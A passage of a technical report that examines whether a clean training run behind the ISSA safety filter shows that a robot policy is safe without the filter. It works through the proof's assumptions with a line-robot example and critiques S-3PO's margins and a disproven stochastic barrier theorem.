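| Proposals | Filtered run | Unfiltered run | Imaginary costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0.5 | 7, 8, 9, 9.5 | 7, 8, 9, 9.5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2 | 7, 9, 10 | 7, 9, 11 | 0, 1 |
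| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 7, 9, 10, 10, 10 | 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 0, 1, 2, 2 |

The cautious policy reaches indices of −2, −1 and −0.5. Each is below the bound of 0, so the filter never acts and removing it changes nothing.

The policy that always proposes 2 moves the robot from 7 to 9 without an intervention. Its next proposal would take the robot to 11, where the index is 1, so the filter replaces 2 with 1. The robot stops at 10, and the imaginary cost is 1 − 0 = 1. Without the filter, the robot goes over the drop.

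If the filter intervenes even once, the unfiltered run becomes unsafe. Until the first intervention, both runs have carried out the same proposals and are in the same safe state. The filter then rejects a proposal that would raise the index above 0, and the unfiltered robot carries it out. The unfiltered run therefore first becomes unsafe at the step where the filter first intervenes.

After that step, the imaginary costs no longer describe the unfiltered run. In the bottom row, the filtered robot stays at 10 and has an imaginary cost of 2 at each of the last two steps, while the unfiltered robot reaches indices of 3 and 5. The policy now makes its proposals from different positions in the two runs, and Lemma 5 does not cover how far apart those positions will get.

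### What a clean training record leaves out

ISSA keeps the robot safe whatever action the policy outputs, so a training run without violations is evidence that the filter works but gives very little information about the policy.

With the filter, the policy that always proposes 3 visits 5, 8, 10 and 10, and so does a careful policy that proposes the smaller of 3 and the remaining distance to 10. Their rewards and safety records are the same, but the first policy's imaginary costs are 0, 1 and 3, while the careful policy's are all 0. By Lemma 5, the careful policy can make the same run without the filter.

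The difference may not matter if the filter stays in place. Oh and colleagues prove that a policy trained without knowledge of its filter can eventually perform as well behind that filter as one trained to account for the safety constraints. But the policy may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, which would be disastrous if someone removed the filter.

Other results transfer safety from training to deployment under different conditions. The shield that Carr and colleagues use lists the allowed actions for each situation the agent could be in. They state that any policy that chooses only allowed actions has zero probability of reaching a forbidden state. Their result covers random transitions and agents that cannot observe the full state, but the policy must choose allowed actions in every situation, including those the agent never encounters. Lemma 5 requires the policy to agree with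 the filter only along one run, and its guarantee covers only that run. Wagener and colleagues allow some disagreement and instead bound the probability that the policy becomes unsafe once the interventions stop.

In the terms of *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Lemma 5 requires the filtered run to stay inside the filter-inactive set, where the filter leaves the policy's proposals unchanged. The policy may propose dangerous actions in states outside that set, provided that this run never reaches those states.

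### One policy and one starting state

The filter-inactive set depends on the policy, so a clean run shows nothing about the policy after its next update. Suppose training changes the cautious policy's proposal at position 9 from 0.5 to 1.5. Starting from 7, the filtered robot now ends at 10 and the unfiltered robot at 10.5. In their experiments, Sun and colleagues update the policy every 30,000 steps for 200 rounds in most tasks, so a training log mixes runs of many policies. Low imaginary costs early in the log do not certify the final policy. Applying Lemma 5 to the deployed policy requires running that exact policy behind the filter.

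The starting state matters because it determines which states the policy encounters. For example, suppose a policy proposes a move of 2 at every position below 10 and 0 at 10. From 6, it moves to 8, then to 10, and stays at 10 without the filter intervening. From 7, it reaches 9 and proposes a move to 11, so the filter intervenes. Both starting positions are safe, but a designer who tested only 6 would conclude that the filter was unnecessary.

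If the proposal depends only on the current state, a clean run also certifies every later state on its path, because a run that begins at one of those states follows the rest of the same path. The clean run from 6 therefore covers starts at 8 and 10, but not at 7 or 9. If the filtered run from every possible starting state has zero imaginary cost, applying Lemma 5 to each run guarantees that the unfiltered policy is safe on every trajectory. A robot whose position and speed vary continuously has infinitely many possible starts, and a finite set of test runs covers only those on the tested paths.

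## What the proof assumes

Six assumptions must hold for a clean filtered run to show that the robot can do without its filter. Sun and colleagues state three of them: the dynamics are deterministic, the training model matches the real robot, and ISSA can always find a safe action. The other three come from individual steps of the proof. Any of the six can fail on an ordinary robot, though part of the lemma often still holds.

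### The policy repeats its actions

At each step of the induction, both runs are in the same state, and the proof assumes that the policy proposes the same action in each. A deterministic policy always does, but S-3PO samples every action from a probability distribution during training, so two runs from the same state can diverge at the first step, with or without a filter.

The line robot's coin-tossing policy moves it by 1 or 2 at each step. The robot starts at 7 and takes two steps. In the filtered run, the policy draws 1 and 1, and the robot ends at 9 without an intervention. Someone then removes the filter and runs the policy again from 7. This time it draws 2 and 2, and the robot moves to 9 and then to 11, over the drop.

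The repair is a standard device in probability theory called coupling, which gives two random processes the same source of randomness. Treat the policy as a deterministic function of two inputs, the state and a random draw ξ:

aₜ = π(sₜ, ξₜ).

For the coin-tossing policy, ξₜ is the result of the toss. For a policy that adds normally distributed noise to a mean action, ξₜ is the noise. Suppose we make all the draws ξ₀, ξ₁, ξ₂, … in advance and use the same list in both runs. Each run, taken alone, behaves as it would with fresh draws, so this coupling does not change how often either one fails. With the list fixed, the same state at the same step leads to the same proposal in both runs, so the induction works for each list separately.

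| Moves drawn | Filtered run | Unfiltered run | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 7, 8, 9 | 7, 8, 9 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 7, 8, 10 | 7, 8, 10 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 7, 9, 10 | 7, 9, 10 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 7, 9, 10 | 7, 9, 11 | 1 |

The lemma holds in every row. The filter intervenes on exactly the lists where the unfiltered robot would go over the drop, so both events have the same probability, one in four. Bounds for cases where interventions are rare also start from this equality. A guarantee on every trajectory requires that the filter never intervene on any possible list, including lists that never came up in testing.

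Many policies cannot meet that requirement, because they use normally distributed noise, which has no upper limit. Suppose the robot is at 8 and the policy's proposals have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A proposal of 2 is four standard deviations above the mean, and the policy exceeds it about once in 32,000 draws. Cutting proposals off at 3 does not help, since those between 2 and 3 are still unsafe. Such a policy can avoid interventions on every list only if it stays in states where every action the robot can take is safe.

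Designers often switch the noise off after training and run the robot on the mean action, as Yang and colleagues do. The resulting deterministic policy is different from the one that ran behind the filter. The mean of the coin-tossing policy is a constant move of 1.5, which takes the robot from 7 to 8.5 and then to 10. That run is safe, although the sampled policy fails one time in four. The mean policy can also fail when the sampled policy is safe. Suppose a robot faces an obstacle and its policy steers 30 degrees left or right with equal probability. Every sampled run gets past the obstacle, but the mean action is to drive straight into it. A designer who plans to deploy the mean policy should run that policy behind the filter and apply the lemma to the result.

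The filter may add its own randomness. Sun and colleagues call ISSA deterministic, but in the algorithm that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, the search for a replacement starts in randomly drawn directions, so the same rejected proposal can get slightly different replacements on different runs. This doesn't affect the lemma, because the search begins only after a proposal fails the test, and the filtered and unfiltered runs diverge at that step anyway.

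### The world is deterministic

On ice, the next state depends on chance as well as on the action, so we write it as f(s, a, w), where w is the noise at that step. Coupling still works if both runs use the same noise. We cannot replay a gust of wind for a physical robot, but the proof does not require it. We want to know how often the unfiltered robot fails, and that does not depend on whether a filtered robot was exposed to the same gusts.

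Shared noise keeps the two runs together, but both can still be unsafe. Suppose each move of the line robot slips by up to 0.5 in either direction, and the filter checks only where the robot would go without slipping. At 9, the policy proposes a move of 1, which the filter accepts because it would take the robot to 10. The robot then slips forward by 0.5, reaches 10.5, and goes over the drop. Because the filter did not intervene, the two trajectories are identical, and both are unsafe.

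The test therefore has to cover every outcome of the noise, so the filter should accept a proposal only if s + a + 0.5 ≤ 10. If it then never intervenes, both robots are safe however they slip. The converse no longer holds for a single run. At 9, this stricter filter rejects a proposal of 1, but an unfiltered robot that slips back by 0.2 would land safely on 9.8. The equivalence holds again over all noise outcomes together, because if the unfiltered robot is safe however it slips, every proposal it makes passes the worst-case test and the filter never intervenes.

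The experiments in Sun and colleagues already include some randomness, because the simulator puts a new goal in a random place each time the robot reaches one. The filter's test covers every possible placement, since moving the goal does not change the distance to any obstacle. But the policy responds to the goal, so a run without violations covers only the sequence of goals that came up in it.

Sun and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both say that their methods extend easily to stochastic dynamics, though Zhao and colleagues leave the extension to future work. The extension is fairly easy when the noise has a known limit, but not when the noise is unbounded. Suppose the slip follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The robot's strongest retreat is a move of −3, so even at full retreat from 10 it has a 0.13% chance of slipping forward by more than 3 and going over.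 Starting further back makes the chance smaller but never zero. Every action from every position carries some risk, so no invariant safe set exists and a worst-case test would reject every proposal. A filter can at most bound the probability of failure.

Stronger motors would not solve this, because the robot commits to its move before it slips. A controller that reacts continuously seems better suited, because it can push back as soon as a disturbance moves the robot toward the edge. For a few years, researchers had a theorem that a fairly gentle push was enough.

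### A false theorem about continuous noise

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, considered systems that move continuously under the influence of Brownian motion. Brownian motion, written W, is a random path whose change over any period of length t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance t, whatever happened before. The safe set consists of the states where a function h is zero or positive, and h falls to zero at its edge. As the system moves, h changes according to

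dh = m dt + b dW,

where m, the drift, is the average rate of change of h and b is the strength of the noise in it. The controller can influence m through its choice of action. Clark called h a zero control barrier function if, wherever h is positive, some action achieves

m ≥ −h.

His theorem states that if the system starts in the safe set and the controller always chooses such an action, the system stays in that set forever with probability one.

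Without noise, this is correct. If h never falls at a rate greater than its current value, it shrinks at most exponentially and never reaches zero. With noise, the condition restricts only the average change in h, and a system can leave the safe set even when that average is zero.

In *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold*, Clark and Fan (2023) showed that Clark's earlier theorem and its proof are both invalid. Their counterexample is a system with no controller. The state x is Brownian motion starting at 0, the safe set is x ≥ 0, and h(x) = x. The drift of h is 0, which is at least −h wherever h is positive, so the condition holds. The theorem then implies that Brownian motion never goes below 0. But at any time after the start, its value is normally distributed around 0 and is negative with probability one half.

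Starting well inside the safe set only delays the failure. If the path starts at 1, the probability that it has crossed zero is about 32% by time 1 and 92% by time 100.

The error in the proof is subtle. Clark compares h with a second process, U, that is easier to analyze. He picks a small level θ, no higher than the starting value of h, and starts U at θ. While h is below θ, U receives the same noise as h and drifts down at rate θ, which is at least as fast as h can drift down there. While h is above θ, U stays constant. If U never rises above h, then h can fall a given amount below zero only if U does too, and choosing a small enough θ makes that as unlikely as desired.

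The proof that U never rises above h uses induction on the crossings of the level θ. If the claim holds at one crossing, it holds until the next. This covers all of time only if the sequence of crossings reaches arbitrarily late times, and for Brownian motion it does not. Once the path reaches θ, it is equally likely to be above or below θ at any later moment. This symmetry lets So and colleagues show that the path crosses back immediately with probability one. The same is true of every later crossing, so infinitely many crossings fall at a single moment and the induction never gets past it.

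So and colleagues list five papers that had used the theorem. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022) had already raised doubts in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, which describes a system constantly pushed toward the edge of its safe set. A controller that satisfies Clark's condition can cancel the push exactly at the edge, but this leaves only the noise, which can carry the system out of the set.

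The corrected condition comes from the reciprocal B = 1/h, which grows to infinity as the system approaches the edge. Keeping B finite therefore keeps the system safe. Clark had an earlier theorem about such functions, and its proof used the same kind of induction. So and colleagues could neither complete that proof nor find a counterexample, so they proved the theorem in a different way. It requires the drift of B to be at most α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. By Itô's formula, the rule for differentiating functions of a noisy process, the drift of 1/h is −m/h² + b²/h³. Setting this to be at most α(h) and multiplying by −h² gives

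m − b²/h ≥ −h² α(h).

If the system starts strictly inside the safe set and the controller always meets this condition, the system stays safe with probability one.

With b = 1, the new term b²/h requires h to drift away from the edge at a rate of about 10 when h is 0.1, and about 100 when h is 0.01. Clark's original condition allowed h to drift toward the edge. Plain Brownian motion, which has zero drift, fails the corrected condition near the edge, as it should.

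Even a drift that grows without limit can fail to keep the system from the edge if it grows too slowly. For b = 1, So and colleagues show that a system with a drift of 1/√h has a positive probability of reaching the edge. With a drift of 1/(2h) or 1/h, it never does.

*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2021) compares a simple system with and without noise. Its state x has to stay below 1 and tends to grow at rate x, so the controller has to push back. Without noise, a push of −1 at the edge is enough. With noise, the required push goes to minus infinity as x approaches 1, which no motor can supply. The paper proposes a milder condition that takes less control effort but guarantees only a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, instead of certainty. Nishimura and Hoshino state the general problem: to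 make a set invariant with probability one, either the noise must vanish at its edge or the control must generally become unbounded there.

For a robot with real motors, the lemma holds under noise only if the designer can bound the noise and the filter accounts for all of it.

### The filter leaves safe actions alone

One direction of the proof shows that if the unfiltered run is safe, the filter never intervenes. This step requires the filter to accept every action that leads from one safe state to another. ISSA does, but many filters are more cautious and reject some of these actions.

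Suppose the barrier filter lets the line robot use at most half of its remaining room in each step. At position 6 the robot has 4 units of room, so it can go no further than 8. If the policy proposes 3 at position 6 and 0 everywhere else, then without the filter the robot moves to 9 and stays there, which is safe. With the filter, it moves to 8 and stays there. The two runs differ and the imaginary cost is φ(9) − φ(8) = −1 − (−2) = 1, even though the policy has done nothing unsafe.

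An action that passes the barrier test leaves at least half of the previous room, so it cannot take the robot over the drop. If the barrier filter never intervenes, the run would still be identical and safe without it. A designer who only wants to know whether the filter can be removed can therefore use a barrier filter, but an intervention no longer proves that the policy would have failed. During training, the imaginary cost would also discourage some safe behaviour and probably reduce reward.

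Sun and colleagues suggest that other filters of this family could replace ISSA, as long as they keep the system inside a safe set, but leave this to future work. Zhao and colleagues show that, in continuous time, these filters all require the safety index φ to change at a rate of at most −η(φ), and that they differ in the function η. In a barrier filter, η(φ) is a positive constant times φ. This limits how fast the index may rise while it is still negative, so the robot has to slow down as it approaches the edge of the safe set. The safe set algorithm, on which ISSA builds, sets no limit while the index is negative.

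There are two ways to restore the equivalence. The first is to relax the barrier rule by lowering the fraction of room the robot must keep from one half to zero. The rule then requires only that the next position be safe, and the barrier filter becomes the projection filter. However, the robot no longer slows down early, a behavior that is useful when the model is slightly wrong. The second is to keep the filter and claim instead that it is inactive if and only if every step of the unfiltered run passes its test. This is true of any filter that changes only the proposals that fail its test. It is weaker than the published lemma, because a run can fail the barrier test at some step and still be safe.

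### A safe action always exists

ISSA can replace a dangerous proposal only if some action passes its test. Zhao and colleagues prove that one always does, under these conditions:

- The robot moves in a plane and avoids obstacles, and both the robot and the obstacles count as circles.
- Its speed, acceleration and turning rate relative to an obstacle are within known limits, and the acceleration and turning rate can be zero.
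- For every combination of acceleration and turning rate within those limits, some control input produces it.
- The time between control steps is vanishingly short.
- At most one obstacle at a time is safety-critical, meaning that its index is zero or higher.

Sun and colleagues adopt essentially the same list. Zhao and colleagues describe the conditions as easy to meet in practice, which seems optimistic because no digital controller has vanishing time steps and crowded spaces often contain several critical obstacles at once. The third condition is also doubtful for some of the robots in Sun and colleagues' experiments, which include a four-legged one with eight control inputs. The theorem may therefore not cover the safe training they observed on such robots.

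Zhao and colleagues tested what happens when a filter wrongly assumes vanishingly short time steps. A simulated robot that could set its speed and turning rate had to avoid one obstacle, with a control step every 0.01 seconds. They ran it for 100 steps with each of two versions of the filter. The version that used the true step length steadily lowered the safety index to below zero. The other calculated its actions as if the steps lasted 0.00001 seconds, and the index jumped to a large positive value between steps 50 and 60. The index changes almost linearly over such short steps, but over longer ones it can curve enough that an action that lowers it at first raises it by the end of the step.

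They then proved the theorem for finite time steps, replacing the fourth condition with three requirements. For example, suppose a robot has a top speed of 2 metres per second, can accelerate or brake at 4 metres per second squared, and can turn at up to 1 radian per second.

1. The steps have to be short enough. Their formula limits this robot to steps of about 0.12 seconds.
2. The margin σ in the safety index must exceed the distance by which the robot can approach an obstacle in one step. With steps of 0.02 seconds, this is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04 metres.
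3. The weight k on the robot's approach speed must be at least (top speed + η₀/dt) divided by the weaker of the strongest braking and the strongest acceleration. Here dt is the length of a step and η₀ is the drop in the index that the filter demands per step when an unsafe robot is heading straight for an obstacle. With η₀ = 0.04, k has to be (2 + 2)/4 = 1 second, twice the half second that was enough with vanishing steps.

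The finite-step version also assumes that acceleration and turning rate stay constant between control steps. It makes the last condition in the list stricter by requiring that no second obstacle be close enough to become critical within one step.

That condition fails when a robot is between two vehicles closing in from the front and back. Braking raises the risk of a collision with the rear vehicle, and accelerating raises the risk with the front one, so there may be no action that passes the test. ISSA would then refine its grid of candidate actions indefinitely, so the controller would need a time limit and a fallback such as full braking.

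This undermines the safety of training directly, because the filtered robot itself may crash. The effect on the lemma is smaller. Neither direction of the induction requires a safe replacement, since the filter makes no replacements in a clean run. But the argument that every intervention has a positive imaginary cost relied on the replacement passing the test. Suppose the policy proposes a swerve that would raise the index to 0.2, while the fallback of full braking would raise it to 0.3. The filter intervenes, but the imaginary cost is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Counting interventions directly would catch this case.

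Counting does not protect the robot during training. To do that, the designer has to find an invariant safe set for all the obstacles together, so that the filter keeps the robot from getting between the two vehicles.

### Training and deployment share the same dynamics

Sun and colleagues assume that the real robot responds to actions exactly as the training simulator does. They leave mismatches to future work and suggest handling them with robust safe control, which means designing the filter for a range of possible dynamics.

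Small differences can matter because good policies often operate close to the limit. In simulation, the line robot's careful policy, which proposes the smaller of 3 and the remaining distance to 10, never triggers the filter. Suppose the real robot's wheels are slightly larger than the simulated ones, so every move is 10% longer. At 8, the policy proposes 2, but the robot moves 2.2, which takes it to 10.2 and over the drop.

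Sensor errors have the same effect. If the robot is at 8 but its sensor reports 7.8, the careful policy again moves it by 2.2. The proof requires the policy to receive the same information in both runs, but simulators often supply exact positions that a real robot can only estimate.

An obvious fix is for the filter to allow for the error. If moves may be up to 10% longer than in the simulator, the filter should accept a forward move only if s + 1.1a ≤ 10. At 8, this limits the robot to a move of about 1.8, so the filter would catch the careful policy during training.

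But one clean simulated run behind this stricter filter is still not enough. Suppose a policy proposes 1 at position 8, 0 at position 9, and 3 everywhere else. The simulated robot moves from 8 to 9 and stays there, and every proposal passes the stricter test. The real robot moves from 8 to 9.1, which is safe, but the simulated robot never visited that position. The policy proposes 3 there, and the move takes the robot over the drop, to 12.4. The stricter filter allows for the error in a single step, but earlier errors can put the robot in states that the simulated run never tested. To extend the guarantee to the real robot, the designer needs to show that the policy's proposals pass in every state the robot could reach under any of the possible dynamics. Running the simulation with many different move lengths gives weaker evidence but is much easier.

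A mismatch can arise even during training. If ISSA relies on an inaccurate learned model, a lack of interventions shows only that the model predicted no danger.

The proof also assumes that deployment episodes are no longer than training episodes. Sun and colleagues limit training episodes to 1,000 steps, so a run without violations doesn't show what would happen at step 1,001 unless it has already returned to an earlier state. In that case, a deterministic policy in a deterministic environment would keep repeating the same loop.

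### The filter's safe set matches the user's

Lemma 5 is about the safety index φ, but a user usually cares about something simpler, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. Sun and colleagues write the user's specification as φ₀ ≤ 0. For collision avoidance, φ₀ = d_min − d, the minimum allowed distance minus the actual distance. The index φ adds a margin and a term for the robot's speed, so φ and φ₀ can differ in sign.

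Suppose again that the minimum distance is 1 metre, the margin is 0.1 and k is half a second. A robot 0.8 metres from an obstacle and moving away at 1 metre per second has an index of

φ = 0.1 + 1 − 0.8 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.2,

so it counts as safe. Yet φ₀ = 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so it is violating the user's specification. Lemma 5 requires only φ ≤ 0 at the start, so it would accept a run that begins in this state.

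The fix is to require φ₀ ≤ 0 at the start as well. To come closer than 1 metre, a robot that starts at least that far away must pass through a distance of exactly 1 metre while the distance is not increasing. At that moment, φ = σ − k × ḋ, where ḋ is zero or negative, so φ is at least σ = 0.1. If φ never rises above zero, the robot therefore stays at least 1 metre away. This reasoning does not depend on the filter, so it also applies to the unfiltered run.

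The proof assumes that the index can be checked at every instant. With finite time steps, a robot might be outside the line at one check and inside it at the next. This is one reason Zhao and colleagues require the margin to exceed the distance the robot can close in a single step. In practice, they also recommend tightening the filter's test slightly.

With the extra starting condition, a filtered run without interventions implies that the unfiltered robot keeps its distance. The converse has no such fix, because the filter may still intervene on a robot that would keep its distance without it, such as the one that always brakes late. S-3PO would train that robot to slow down earlier than the user asked.

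The user's specification may also leave something out. A robot can stay a metre away from every obstacle and still tip over on a sharp turn, and neither φ nor φ₀ would change when it fell.

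## When the filter intervenes rarely rather than never

Lemma 5 covers runs in which the filter never intervenes. S-3PO, the algorithm it was written for, limits only the average imaginary cost over many runs, so individual runs may still contain interventions. Sun and colleagues expect that a policy with no imaginary cost on average will also commit no violations on average without the filter, but they leave the proof to future work.

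Lemma 5 is enough to prove the claim if the average is exactly zero, but if the average is even slightly above zero, the filter could still be intervening on every run.

### One constraint instead of a thousand

Keeping the imaginary cost at zero throughout a 1,000-step run means satisfying a thousand constraints, one for each step. In *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) estimate that the work of handling these constraints separately grows nearly with the cube of the number of steps. Their algorithm, SCPO, constrains only the highest cost in the run, because if that is within the limit, so is every other. S-3PO adopts this construction.

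Reinforcement learning algorithms work with sums over a run, and a maximum is not a sum. SCPO turns it into one by keeping a running maximum and counting only the increases:

Dₜ = max{Cₜ − Mₜ, 0},

where Cₜ is the cost at step t and Mₜ is the highest cost before that step. At the first step, D₀ is simply C₀. The line robot that starts at 7 and always proposes 2 has imaginary costs of 0, 1, 2 and 2:

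| Position | Imaginary cost | Highest before | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | none | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The increases add up to 2, which is the highest cost in the run.

In the last two rows the robot is at the same position and makes the same proposal, but the increase is 1 the first time and 0 the second. Position and proposal therefore no longer determine the increase. SCPO restores the Markov property by adding M to the state. It also leaves the increases undiscounted, because discounted increases would not add up to the maximum.

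The single constraint is then

J_D = E[D₀ + D₁ + … + D_H] = E[highest cost in the run] ≤ w,

where H is the last step and w is the limit. S-3PO uses the imaginary cost for C and sets w to zero.

Zhao and colleagues present this as a rewrite of a problem that limits the mean cost at each step to w, but it is stricter when w is positive. If every run has a cost of 1 at one random step out of 1,000, the mean cost at each step is 0.001, but the mean of each run's highest cost is 1. The two versions agree at w = 0 if costs are never negative.

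The construction makes it harder to train the network that predicts how much further the running maximum will rise. Once the maximum reaches its final value, the correct prediction is zero for the rest of the run, so most training targets are zero. SCPO discards examples with zero targets until they are as common as the others. S-3PO instead gives extra weight to errors where the prediction exceeds the previous step's target, because the remaining rise can only shrink during a run.

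### How S-3PO updates the policy

S-3PO has to choose its next policy before running it, so it predicts the effect of a change from runs of the current policy, πₖ. The prediction relies on two advantages. The reward advantage A(s, a) is how much more reward the robot can expect by taking action a in state s and then following πₖ than by following πₖ from s onwards. The cost advantage A_D is the same comparison for the running-maximum cost.

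The update picks the policy π with the highest predicted reward advantage, subject to two constraints:

E[KL(π ‖ πₖ)] ≤ δ

J_D(πₖ) + E[A_D] + 2(H + 1) ε √(δ/2) ≤ 0

The KL divergence measures how much the new policy's action probabilities differ from the old one's. Limiting it to δ keeps π inside a "trust region" around πₖ, where the predictions are fairly reliable.

The other constraint adds up the current policy's mean highest cost, the predicted change in it, and a margin for error. The margin is needed because the prediction uses the states that the current policy πₖ visits, while the new policy π may visit others. The factor ε is the largest absolute change in expected cost that the new policy's actions cause in any single state.

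In their experiments, Sun and colleagues limit runs to 1,000 steps and set δ to 0.02. The margin is then 2 × 1,001 × √0.01 × ε, or about 200ε. If an update changes the expected cost by 0.01 in even one state, the margin is at least 2. For comparison, the line robot's imaginary cost cannot exceed 3.

The constraint becomes even more restrictive once training has succeeded. If πₖ has a mean cost of zero, no new policy can lower it, so the predicted change in cost is zero or positive. The constraint can then hold only if ε is zero, which means the new policy must leave the expected cost unchanged in every state.

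The published margin also appears to be too small. SCPO's proof takes an inequality that is valid for an average over states and applies it to a sum over all 1,001 steps. When we redo the derivation for a sum, the margin grows by a factor of √1,001, to about 6,300ε. Each step contributes at most ε to the predicted improvement, so the total can be at most 1,001ε. With the corrected margin, no update from a policy with a positive mean cost could satisfy the constraint.

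Zhao and colleagues report that in one task their estimated upper bound stayed within about 0.001 of the true cost, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05. With a margin of 200ε, a fit that close would require ε to be about 0.000005, unless predicted improvements happened to cancel the margin. The plotted estimate seems more likely to have used a much smaller margin than the theory requires.

### The recovery step

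Sun and colleagues say that approximation errors can make the constraints impossible to satisfy. The size of the margin suggests that this could also happen without errors. In either case, S-3PO falls back on a recovery step from an earlier algorithm, Constrained Policy Optimization. The step ignores reward and looks for the policy change within the trust region that most reduces the estimated cost.

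S-3PO does not accept the resulting policy immediately. It tests the full change first, and if that fails, it shrinks the change to 80% of its size and tests again, up to 100 times. A change passes if it meets these conditions:

- The average KL divergence is at most δ.
- The estimated cost does not rise.
- The estimated reward does not fall. S-3PO waives this condition for an initial number of updates, so that the policy becomes safe before it becomes good at the task.

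The published algorithm's cost condition allows a small rise if the current cost plus the margin is below the limit. With a limit of zero, that sum is never below the limit, so the condition never allows a rise.

This condition is much weaker than the original constraint. A policy with a mean imaginary cost of 0.5 could keep that cost through every later update and still pass each test. The recovery step lowers the cost when it works, but it cannot guarantee that the cost ever reaches zero.

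### What Theorem 6 establishes

Theorem 6 is Sun and colleagues' main result about S-3PO. It states that the algorithm converges, with the filter in place, to a policy with no imaginary cost in expectation. It also states that no update lowers the expected discounted reward by more than

√(2δ) γ ε_R / (1 − γ),

where ε_R is the largest expected reward advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy in any state.

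The proof just cites SCPO's Proposition 2, which is only about reward. SCPO's Proposition 1 would be more relevant, because it bounds the new policy's mean highest cost by the limit if the update satisfies the cost constraint. But it relies on the margin that appears to be too small, and it doesn't cover recovery steps. Neither proposition shows that a series of updates converges. The cited proof therefore doesn't establish that S-3PO reaches zero imaginary cost, though the algorithm is designed to do so.

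The reward bound has problems too. With δ = 0.02 and γ = 0.99, the printed formula allows a loss of about 20ε_R per update. But the inequality Zhao and colleagues derive it from gives (1 − γ)² in the denominator, which would allow a loss of about 2,000ε_R.

The derivation also assumes that the current policy meets the cost limit. In that case, S-3PO could always leave the policy unchanged, so the best permitted update has a predicted reward advantage of at least zero. If the current policy exceeds the limit, S-3PO can't leave it unchanged and may have to give up some reward to reduce the cost.

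### If the average is exactly zero

Suppose that training nevertheless produces a policy whose mean highest imaginary cost is exactly zero. Sun and colleagues do not work out the consequences, so we derive them from Lemma 5.

ISSA's imaginary cost is never negative, so neither is the highest cost in a run. If runs with a positive highest cost had a probability above zero, the mean highest cost would also be above zero. So a mean of zero implies that the filter intervenes with probability zero.

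If the filtered and unfiltered runs use the same random draws, as in the coupling argument, Lemma 5 applies to almost every list of draws, so the two runs are identical and safe with probability one. Conversely, if the unfiltered policy is safe with probability one, the filter intervenes with probability zero and the mean is zero. So for ISSA, the equivalence that Sun and colleagues left open holds when the mean is zero, and it gives an almost-sure guarantee.

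The argument works only if the cost cannot be negative. Suppose the line robot uses the filter that also limits each move to 2 in either direction, and at position 9 a policy proposes −3 or 2 with equal probability. The filter changes −3 to −2, for an imaginary cost of −1, and 2 to 1, for an imaginary cost of 1. The mean imaginary cost over one-step runs is therefore zero, even though the robot would go over the drop half the time without the filter.

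A policy with normally distributed noise cannot meet a budget of zero if it has any chance of reaching states where a whole range of actions is unsafe. For the robot whose noisy proposals at position 8 exceed the safe limit about once in 32,000 draws, the mean imaginary cost of a step from there is about 0.0000036. Less noise would reduce this number but never to zero. The result for a budget of zero is therefore useful mainly for deterministic policies and policies whose noise has a hard limit.

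A finite number of runs cannot confirm that a mean is exactly zero, just as a clean test record cannot rule out failures. S-3PO collects only enough steps between updates for 30 full-length runs.

### How often the two runs part

If the average is positive, some runs contain interventions, and we need to know how many. We also derive the bounds below in this report, again assuming shared random draws.

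The filtered and unfiltered runs are identical until the first intervention. Let N be the number of interventions in a filtered run. The runs part only if N is at least 1, so by Markov's inequality

P(the runs part) = P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N].

The expected number of interventions is the sum of the probabilities of an intervention at each step. If that probability is 0.0001 at every step, the expected number over 1,000 steps is 0.1, so the filtered and unfiltered runs diverge at most 10% of the time. With ISSA, the unfiltered robot also becomes unsafe at most 10% of the time, because it leaves the safe set at exactly the step where the filter would first have intervened.

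Sun and colleagues report their lowest rate, an average of 0.0001 interventions per step, for a four-legged robot. In their other tasks the rate is at least 0.006, so over 1,000 steps the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

The true probability may be much lower than the bound if the interventions cluster in a few runs. A designer can avoid this problem by measuring the share of runs with at least one intervention. With an accurate model and ISSA, that share directly estimates how often the robot would become unsafe without the filter, and the designer can measure it with the filter still on.

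Wagener and colleagues prove a version of this bound that also covers random transitions and imperfect filters. The probability that a policy becomes unsafe without interventions is at most the probability that it becomes unsafe with them, plus the probability that it ever proposes an action that would trigger one. They divide the unfiltered policy's unsafe runs into those that include such a proposal and those that don't. Unsafe runs without such a proposal are at least as likely when the filter is in place, so their total probability is at most the filtered policy's probability of becoming unsafe.

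### How much the reward can change

Removing the filter may also change how well the robot does its task. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward for one step. If the first intervention is at step T, the filtered and unfiltered runs earn the same rewards before T, and from then on they differ by at most R at each step. After discounting, the total difference is at most

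γᵀR + γᵀ⁺¹R + γᵀ⁺²R + … = γᵀR / (1 − γ).

When the filter never intervenes during a run, the policy earns the same reward with or without it. If p is the probability that the filter intervenes at least once in a run, the expected discounted rewards with and without the filter therefore differ by at most pR/(1 − γ).

When we know the risk at each step, we can do better, because late interventions matter less. Suppose the probability of an intervention is at most q at every step. Multiplying the difference for each possible T by q and adding the results gives

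|difference in expected reward| ≤ qR / (1 − γ)².

With q = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the difference is at most R, or one step's worth of reward. The discounted total can vary by up to 100R, so this is 1% of its range. Using only p = 0.1 would give a bound of 10R. Without discounting, the same q over 1,000 steps gives a difference of at most about 50R out of a possible 1,000R.

The bound applies in both directions. An unfiltered robot might get less reward because it crashes, or more because it can take a shortcut through a forbidden area.

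### Small corrections on every run

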